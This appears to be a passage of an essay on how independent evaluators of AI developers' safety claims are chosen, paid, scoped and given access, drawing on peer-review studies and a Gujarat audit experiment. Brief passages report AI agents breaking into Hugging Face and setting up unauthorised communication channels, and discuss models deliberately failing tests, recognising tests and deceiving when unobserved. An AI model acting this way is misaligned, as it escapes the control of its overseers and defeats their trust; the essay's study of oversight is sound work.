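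These counts make reviewers look worse than they are, because someone relying on a review mainly needs the verdict to be right. A reviewer can reject a paper with nine errors after finding only one of them. A participant in a *BMJ* experiment made this point in a letter to Times Higher Education. He had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list.

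*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the *BMJ* trial, gives the reviewers' verdicts. All three papers were bad enough that they should have been rejected. Between 58% and 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, depending on the paper and the group. The other 24% to 42% let a badly flawed paper through in some form, so the 30% in the example is realistic for this kind of review.

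Reviewers who had taken a day's workshop or a self-taught course were more likely to reject the second paper (84% and 92%, respectively) than those without training (76%). The trained reviewers also found about one more major error. Six months later, the difference in errors found was no longer significant, but Schroter and colleagues reported that 91% of the self-taught group still rejected the third paper, compared with 74% of the untrained group. The training may have made these reviewers harsher without making them more discerning.

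The trial could not distinguish the two, because every paper in it was flawed and a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. In the example, if training cut the pass rate for flawed claims from 30% to 8% and left the rate for sound claims at 90%, the chance that a passed claim was flawed would fall from 7.7% to 2.2%. If training also cut the pass rate for sound claims to 24%, that chance would stay at 7.7%. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the same reviewer's false-alarm rate.

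### What happens when two committees judge the same paper

Where planting errors to test reviewers isn't possible, two groups can judge the same work to see whether they agree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the full results for 2014. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

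*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for 2021, when committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Committees rejected 50.6% of the papers that their counterparts had accepted. One committee's acceptance of a paper therefore roughly doubled the chance that the other would accept it, but to only about 50%.

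Most of this disagreement between reviewers would not arise over a safety claim. Conferences judge papers on how interesting they are as well as whether they are correct, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, came from personal opinion. Many decisions were also close. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior members of the 2021 committees about papers on which the committees had reached different decisions, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper with no real disagreement.

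Other results from 2021 are more worrying for anyone who relies on a panel of experts. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a faulty method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers for a fatal flaw even though one of the two committees had accepted them and had selected one of the four for special attention. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The committees also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, a judgement closer to the one a safety reviewer makes. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common.

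Agreement within a panel should also count for somewhat less when its members have talked to each other. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. Those scores were recorded after reviewers had read each other's comments and adjusted their scores. Huang's model cannot distinguish this convergence from a shared perception of quality, so it overstates how consistent separate committees would be. Someone reading a joint report by five experts cannot make that distinction either, unless each expert recorded a view before the discussion.

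Even committees that agreed perfectly could be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence wrote, "Consistency does not imply correctness", and gave the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting the references. This matters more now that people use AI models as reviewers. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can be considerably more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS, but the models may agree because they have learned the same habits.

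Planted errors also help to distinguish agreement from accuracy here. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so using several systems helped. But all eleven missed the other seven, and if their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all of them missing any particular error would have been less than 1 in 6,000.

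All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without it, a reader should wonder whether they ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but none of the systems raised this. An AI system decided which errors the reviewers had caught, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions, so the exact scores are uncertain. Like the *BMJ* trial, the study did not measure false alarms.

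### What carries over to reviewers with more time

The *BMJ* reviewers spent about two hours on a paper, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. They were unpaid, knew they were taking part in a study, and could not question the authors. An embedded evaluator has weeks or months, can rerun an analysis, and can ask an engineer what a sentence in the report means. The extra time and access should raise the detection rate, perhaps by a lot, but none of these experiments measured the increase.

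However, errors in safety claims are probably harder to find than the errors in these studies. Schroter and colleagues noted that the *BMJ* would not normally send papers as poor as theirs out for review, and Litvak had to discard a first set of errors because the AI systems found them too easily. A risk report that has been through several rounds of internal checking is unlikely to contain nine major mistakes. If it understates the risk, the cause may be one bad premise that seems natural to everyone involved.

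More time alone does little to help a reviewer find omissions. Litvak ran some of the models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs produced no new findings, which suggests that repeated reading by one reviewer is much less useful than a reading by a different reviewer. Access helps more, because it lets a reviewer compare the document with the system. Someone with access to Anthropic's systems could have discovered the gap in its filters, which even a very patient reader could not have found from the company's February report.

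Reviewers also differ enormously in how many errors they catch, and credentials such as specialism are an unreliable guide to who is good. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best AI systems caught between 61% and 81% of the errors that researchers had planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Two other systems that their makers had tuned for machine learning caught under 3% of the errors in that field.

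The experiments with planted errors provide almost no evidence about deference, because the reviewers had little to gain by pleasing the authors. Embedding could increase deference, since an evaluator who spends months inside a company makes friends there and has more access to lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that embedding cuts a careful reviewer's pass rate for flawed claims from 30% to 10%, but also creates a 50% chance that the reviewer defers. A claim that passes the embedded reviewer then has a 12.6% chance of being flawed, compared with 7.7% for a claim that passes the careful outsider. On these figures, embedding makes a favourable verdict more informative only if the chance of deference stays below about 23%.

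### What a relying reader should ask

Few readers will have exact figures for the formula, but they can still ask about the quantities in it. The most basic is the detection rate, the share of flawed claims this reviewer would have stopped, which needs to be compared with the share of sound claims the reviewer would have stopped. The best evidence would be the reviewer's results on a mix of sound documents and ones with planted errors. Without those results, a reader can at least find out what the reviewer had access to beyond the developer's report and how much time the reviewer had.

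A reviewer's record helps to estimate how likely the reviewer is to be deferential. Suppose the reviewer who was equally likely to be careful or deferential has passed ten different claims in a row, each with the original 20% chance of a flaw. A careful reviewer would pass all ten only about 8% of the time, so the chance that this reviewer is deferential rises from 50% to 92%. In the model, one adverse verdict would reduce that chance to zero. In reality, an adverse verdict that did the developer no harm would be much weaker evidence against deference.

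If several reviewers agree, the reader should ask what could have led them to agree if the claim were false. They may rely on the same funder, depend on the same developer for access, have used the same test results supplied by the developer, or have read each other's drafts. Agreement between two reviewers with different methods and sources of income can be stronger evidence than agreement among five who share both.

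The reader also needs to know how many reviewers the developer approached, how many reached a verdict, and who decided which verdicts to publish. This is often the easiest information for a developer to provide, since it reveals nothing about the model. If the developer named its reviewers before they started and all their verdicts are public, the reader can give each one full weight. If the developer will not say how many reviewers it hired, one favourable verdict in the example leaves the chance of a flaw between 7.7% and just under 20%, even when the reviewer who wrote it was careful and honest.

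## Choosing, appointing and paying the reviewer

Someone has to choose and pay the reviewer, decide what other business the reviewer may do with the developer, set the length of the appointment, and have the power to end it. In most industries the company under review does nearly all of this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They ran a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out what happens when companies can't hire their own auditors.

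### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to file a yearly environmental audit with the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports the readings. Before the experiment, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. On paper the scheme had strong safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report.

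The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the existing ones. Under the new rules, each plant had a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the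 auditor's visit. These colleges held a different class of certificate and never competed with the auditors for the same plants. In the first year, the researchers set no penalty for inaccurate readings. In the second, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, while the back-checks found 59% over the limit. They also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because inventing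 an unremarkable figure was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old. The rules therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, and there was no need to recruit more honest ones. That is encouraging for AI, which has few qualified reviewers to choose from.

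The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants under the new rules was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance, and it was the dirtiest plants that had cut their pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. More honest reports thus changed the behaviour of the plants that had reason to fear a penalty. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

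Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a single package, so nobody knows how much random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the accuracy pay each contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. When the accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent, unexpected back-check at one of those plants.

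The researchers had reasons to expect each part to depend on the others. A plant that can shop for an auditor will look for a lenient one, even if the fee comes from a pool. Back-checks do little if auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, and random assignment won't help much if the fee is too small to pay for the measurements. This is an argument rather than a finding, but a developer who adopts only one part of the package can't cite Gujarat as evidence that the part works on its own.

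Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure a plant's waste water again and compare the two numbers, but nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. A back-check could still show whether a reviewer's test scores can be reproduced, or whether the reviewer notices an error planted in a document. But if a fund rewarded reviewers for the accuracy of their overall risk ratings, it would have to compare those ratings with someone else's, and so would be paying for agreement, as the boss does in Prendergast's model.

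### Who selects

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator itself. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) gives Faculty the tasks of attacking Anthropic's models to expose flaws, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic justified the choice by citing Accenture's experience of helping businesses and governments use AI. Someone with that experience may well spot dangers in everyday use that a laboratory specialist would miss, but the experience is less obviously relevant to the claims in Anthropic's risk reports, which concern catastrophes.

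Anthropic's deal with Faculty is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. Extra evaluators protect against one reviewer's blind spots, but they offer little protection against a company choosing reviewers likely to favour it if that company chooses them all.

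The alternative is for a third party to assign the reviewer, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Suppose, using the invented figures from the previous section, that 20% of claims are flawed and that five evaluators are qualified to review them. Four are careful, and each passes 30% of flawed claims and 90% of sound ones. The fifth defers to the developer and passes everything. A developer that knows this and wants a pass will hire the fifth, and a favourable verdict then leaves the chance of a flaw at 20%. If a third party picks one of the five at random, a favourable verdict lowers that chance to 10.7%.

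Developers would probably object to admitting a reviewer they had no part in choosing. They already fear that embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. As a compromise, the developer could strike one name from the list before the draw. In the example, striking a careful evaluator would raise the chance of a flaw after a pass only from 10.7% to 11.4%.

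This compromise stops working when there are too few candidates. If only two evaluators are qualified, one careful and one deferential, striking one name amounts to choosing the other, and the chance of a flaw after a pass goes back to 20%. A random draw between the two would lower it to 14.6%. Small pools are realistic. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and far fewer can judge a specialised question such as whether a model helps to make a pathogen. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, observed that most of the researchers able to evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

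Fathom has proposed that governments license evaluators. Freedman told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators might come to depend on the large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, and a government could withdraw the licence of one caught approving bad claims. However, every auditor in the Gujarat experiment was certified, and if developers can choose any licensed evaluator, the most lenient one still has an advantage.

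A company could also have its board choose the reviewer, instead of the managers who want to launch the product. This requires no law and no extra reviewers, so the shortage of reviewers is no reason to reject it. But directors answer to investors, who may want the launch just as much as the managers do. A trust whose members own no shares would be better placed to choose. Anthropic has such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. A trust's right to request an external review is most useful if the trust can also name the reviewer and receive the report directly. If the trust can only request a review and managers then pick the reviewer, the selection problem remains.

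### Who pays

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. It justified this by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work and the lack of any settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the company had proposed this in a policy framework in June. The justification is reasonable for a temporary arrangement, because no such pool was available and setting one up takes time. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and an arrangement on that scale may be hard to replace once it is running.

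Accenture presumably hopes to earn its investment back, and other developers are the obvious customers. Whether this makes Faculty lenient depends on what those customers want. In Gujarat, the audited firms mostly wanted a clean report at a low price. But in a separate study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors there could charge more if they had a reputation for accuracy. A developer that needs to convince sceptical governments might likewise pay extra for a strict reviewer, at least if it expects to pass.

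METR accepts no payment for its assessments and relies on donors instead. CNBC reported that METR took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. It also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

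Donors can have interests too. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This policy rules out the most direct form of influence, but does not by itself exclude money from people who have invested in those companies. An evaluator with ties to Anthropic's investors and staff might be lenient with Anthropic and hard on its competitors, or might share those people's fears about AI and be hard on every developer.

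METR accepts free use of the companies' models. Testing takes a lot of computing power, so free use lets a non-profit run more tests for the same money, but it is also a payment in kind that a developer can stop. With $71 million in commitments, METR could perhaps now afford to pay for some of it. That would remove a visible conflict of interest but not the larger one, because a developer could still refuse access to an unreleased model at any price. A cheaper remedy is for developers to guarantee free use in advance for a fixed period, whatever the reviewer finds. The reviewer would then have less reason to worry about losing it when writing the report.

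A pooled fund would suit both kinds of evaluator. Developers could pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and the fund would pay reviewers the same amount whether their findings were favourable or not. Companies have shared the cost of inspection before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association became the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects everything from vehicles to medical devices. Because it also insured the boilers, the association presumably lost money when its inspectors missed a fault. An AI fund could not easily copy this incentive for catastrophic risks, because the losses could exceed anything an insurer could pay.

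The Gujarat pool doesn't show whether a levy would work, because the researchers raised the money themselves and never had to collect it from the plants. If developers both pay the levy and run the fund, every reviewer in the field depends on the same people for income, which makes agreement between reviewers much less reassuring. Developers should therefore have no say in how the fund spends its money. A government could run it, though government money brings the government's interests with it.

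Money can relieve the shortage of reviewers, but only gradually. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. New evaluators have to compete for staff with the companies they evaluate, and Hatheway noted that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector. Academics often rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, so a fund that paid only salaries would leave them dependent on the developers.

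### What other business the reviewer may do

Accenture and Anthropic were business partners before they agreed on any evaluation. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint product to help large organisations adopt Claude Code, its programming tool. Under the same partnership, Accenture committed to training 30,000 of its consultants to promote the use of Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A finding that Claude is unsafe would therefore damage something Accenture sells. A pooled fund would not remove this conflict, which would exist even if Anthropic never paid Faculty.

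Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, so it does not depend on either company alone. It would also suffer if a model it had recommended harmed its clients, which gives it a reason to look for faults. But a firm in this position might report a fault to Anthropic promptly and sincerely, and still prefer that its clients never read about it. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

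The evaluators' public letter of September 2026 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator, three of which AFP quoted. The first is that frontier AI companies should neither own nor govern it. This excludes a developer's subsidiary and a rival laboratory, though a rival may be useful for other kinds of checking.

The second condition is that the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies. Tom's Guide mentioned this condition alongside Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, and a programme to train 30,000 people almost certainly counts as significant. The condition is less clear for smaller ties. Free use of models is not commercial business in the ordinary sense, but it may be worth more to a small non-profit than a modest consulting contract is to a large firm. A strict reading would also benefit the evaluators behind the letter by excluding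 consulting firms that compete with them, though this doesn't make the condition wrong.

Under the third condition, an evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. This rules out a bonus for a favourable verdict but allows a flat fee from the developer, so Anthropic can pay Faculty and still comply. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached a similar settlement with the credit rating agencies, which required them to take payment for their ratings upfront. Such rules address the most obvious incentive to favour the client, but not the hope of being hired again, which can exist even if no contract mentions it. The three conditions also allow the developer to choose its own evaluator.

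A ban on other business with the developer reduces the number of available reviewers, because the large firms it would exclude are the ones with staff to spare. In the earlier example, suppose three of the four careful evaluators had contracts with the developer and a ban excluded them. A random draw would then be between one careful and one deferential evaluator, and the chance of a flaw after a pass would rise from 10.7% to 14.6%. This assumes the contracts had not affected the three evaluators' judgement. If the contracts had made all three deferential, the ban would instead lower the chance of a flaw after a pass from 18.0% to 14.6%. A ban is therefore easiest to justify for very large contracts, which are more likely to affect a reviewer's judgement and which few evaluators have.

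Individual reviewers have conflicts of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares until some time later, so an evaluator that hires them may have reviewers with a financial stake in the outcome. Barring them from reviews of their former employer would avoid this conflict, but it may also exclude the only people who understand the company's systems. METR, which works from a research centre that also houses some staff of AI laboratories, has a policy of balancing "required skills and potential bias" case by case. Such a policy is easy to bend, and outsiders can judge it only if the evaluator publishes the exceptions it makes.

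Disclosing conflicts of interest does not reduce the number of available reviewers, so there is little excuse for not doing so. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, includes questions about such conflicts. METR has disclosed its ties to AI companies, but when NPR asked Accenture for comment, the company only referred to the press releases that do not mention the conflict.

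Readers of a disclosure must still guess how much a conflict of interest matters, and the reviewer may underestimate it, as advisers did in the study by Moore and colleagues. A useful disclosure therefore lists the contracts, their value and anyone who works for both the reviewer and the developer, and leaves out the reviewer's assurance that these ties didn't affect the result.

### How long the appointment lasts and who can end it

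Reviewers on short contracts have to think about renewal, while those who stay for years make friends and get used to the company's way of seeing things. Rotation, a rule that reviewers must leave after a set period, limits this familiarity. Gujarat limited auditors to three years in a row, but 29% of their reports were still false. When the company chooses each successor, rotation gives it regular chances to look for someone more agreeable.

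Rotation also has drawbacks when the work is complicated. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments should perhaps last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An embedded evaluator has at least as much to learn, including how the company trains its models and which of its internal tests its staff distrust. Because there are so few evaluators, a developer's next reviewer may well come straight from a competitor, and developers already worry about losing secrets that way.

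A non-renewable term of two or three years would be a better fit, because it would give the reviewer time to learn without the hope of being reappointed. Where an evaluation organisation is too hard to replace, it could stay on but change the people on its team.

A fixed term helps little if the developer can cut it short. Plants in the Gujarat experiment could not dismiss an auditor to get a better report, and auditors could not demand extra money for a good one because their fee was fixed. Embedded evaluators in AI must negotiate such protection. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the important question is what happens after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A contract can give evaluators some protection by limiting dismissal to stated causes, such as leaking secrets, requiring the developer to pay the full fee if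 it ends the work early for any other reason, and leaving the evaluator free to announce that the work has ended. An unpaid evaluator needs a guaranteed period of access instead of the fee.

A review can also fail while the contract is still in force, if the developer's employees stop talking to the reviewer. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who have heard Balesni and Korbak's may decide that talking to an evaluator is too risky. The terms of appointment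 should therefore state what staff may tell the reviewer, and the developer should give staff the same text before the reviewer arrives.

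## Agreeing the scope and the access

Even an independent, competent reviewer who is safe from dismissal can reach a verdict that is almost useless to readers if the developer asked a narrow question or supplied too little evidence to answer it. In the running example, whose figures are invented, a careful reviewer passes 30% of flawed claims and 90% of sound ones, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 7.7%. Suppose the agreed scope covers only a quarter of the places where a flaw might be. The reviewer detects flaws just as well within that quarter, but a claim with a flaw elsewhere passes 90% of the time, like a sound one. Flawed claims then pass 75% of the time overall, and a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only to 17.2%.

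This assumes that nobody drew up the scope with the flaw in mind. If the developer knows where the flaw is and leaves that part out of the scope, flawed and sound claims pass equally often, and a pass leaves the chance of a flaw at 20%, even if every sentence in the review is true.

Readers can adjust for a narrow scope more easily than for a deferential reviewer, as long as the scope is published. They then know which part of the claim the verdict covers and can treat the rest as unreviewed.

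### What each kind of access makes it possible to check

Anyone can test the public model, and it is the right one to test when the claim is about what ordinary users encounter, for example that a chatbot refuses to help them make a pathogen. These tests are poor evidence of what the model could do without its filters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on how fast outsiders can send questions may leave them with too few answers for a statistically significant result. Outsiders who test the public model also can't start until it is already in use.

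A reviewer checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs a version without safeguards, because a refusal and a failure can look the same. Developers sometimes provide one. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version.

A model without filters might still fail a test on purpose. Its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can provide evidence of whether it did. This is the text the model produces while working towards an answer. Without it, a reviewer can hardly check a claim that a low score reflects the model's real limits. Companies often show the public only a summary, so reviewers have to ask for the raw trace. Even the raw trace may be incomplete, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

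A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the values it computes from them as it processes a text. If a developer claims that a thief who stole the model could not easily restore an ability the developer had removed, a reviewer who can retrain the weights can check that claim. A reviewer who can read the activations may be able to tell that a model has recognised a test, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Apollo Research counts models' awareness of being tested among the main limitations of testing only a finished model.

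Training records include the data, the rewards the model received, and checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the model. A reviewer needs these records to check a claim that training did not reward a model for deceiving people, because a model can behave well in every test and still have learned to deceive people when it is not being observed. To check a claim that a company's models have not misbehaved while working inside the company, the reviewer needs logs of that work.

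Staff interviews help reviewers check whether the company does what its documents describe, and can turn up things that reviewers would not have known to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, described employees' value to outside researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They tell you what you're missing." *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an example from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators' data began in July, but several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been setting up unauthorised ways of communicating since at least May.

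A reviewer needs decision documents, such as memos, minutes and drafts, to check a claim that a company followed its own policy. Whoever commissions the compliance review has to decide how much evidence it will use. The least demanding option is to read the policy and the final memos and confirm that every decision the policy requires has a memo. Dated drafts and interviews also let the reviewer tell whether the evidence came before the decision or was assembled afterwards to justify it. The most demanding option lets the reviewer choose which decisions to follow up and compare the paperwork with the systems themselves. Only this option would have had much chance of finding the gap in Anthropic's filters.

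The commissioner must also choose the standard against which the company will be judged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors judge a company against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Reviewers who use only the company's stated policies should say so prominently, since those policies may be weak.

### Levels of assurance and levels of access

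Because reviews differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regarded this as the peak of existing practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks from the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues set this level as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, they can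 rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues don't think the two highest levels are feasible yet, and ask companies and funders to support the research and pilots needed to make them feasible.

So even a good audit at the levels available today depends to some extent on the company's honesty. That may be reasonable, but it makes the audit much less useful to a reader who distrusts the company. The proposal comes partly from interested parties, since its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all have more work if companies adopted it. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. This would prevent a developer from citing an audit of one model long after replacing it.

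Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, for tests of dangerous capabilities. The levels classify what evaluators receive rather than what readers may conclude.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
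| AL2 | "Grey-box": some view of the internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A release with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | "White-box": full view of the internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to clarify what access the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. Companies that sign the code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In their scheme, these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

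The suggested uses are somewhat circular. A model qualifies for the most limited access if it poses little risk, but that may be what the evaluator is supposed to find out. If the developer chooses the access level and underestimates the risk, the review will be shallow and unlikely to correct the mistake. A safer rule would use facts that the developer can't easily distort, such as how much computing power went into training, or would let the evaluator ask for a higher level of access after seeing the first results.

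Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access, ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests and rerun those that go wrong. This reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, so a developer confident in its model also has a reason to want a longer review.

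Deep access does not guarantee high assurance. An evaluator at AL3 can inspect a model's internals but may still have to trust the company's claim that its staff use that same model.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. An evaluator who studies a model's filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and architecture. A malicious evaluator could also use an unfiltered version of the model in a cyberattack.

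Many of the proposed safeguards come from other industries. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations on it remotely, so they never hold a copy. For documents, it can use a supervised reading room, temporary accounts and logs of who opened what. It can also screen the evaluators and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks.

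These safeguards answer most of the objection about leaks, but some of them also restrict the review. Under the usual security rule, evaluators see only what their task requires, and if the developer decides what that is, the developer again controls the scope. A broad non-disclosure agreement can stop evaluators from publishing their findings as well as the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to rely on the summary, and would need a way to test it. Some technical methods for analysing a model without exposing it are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

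The objection is also stronger for some kinds of access than for others. A competitor would learn a lot from training code, and a criminal would learn a lot from a list of weaknesses in the filters. Neither would gain much from a memo showing that managers overruled a safety team, or from a log showing that a filter was off. A developer that cites trade secrets to withhold evidence like the memo or the log should have to explain what a rival could do with it.

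Supervising outside reviewers takes staff time, which is scarce just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers adopt standard terms and appoint one person to coordinate the review. This would help with routine tests, but a review after a serious incident is bound to take up the busiest people's time.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated, whether they concealed their actions, and whether the test they were taking had contributed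 to their behaviour. The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test, which is a fair question but also the one most likely to lead to an explanation outside the model.

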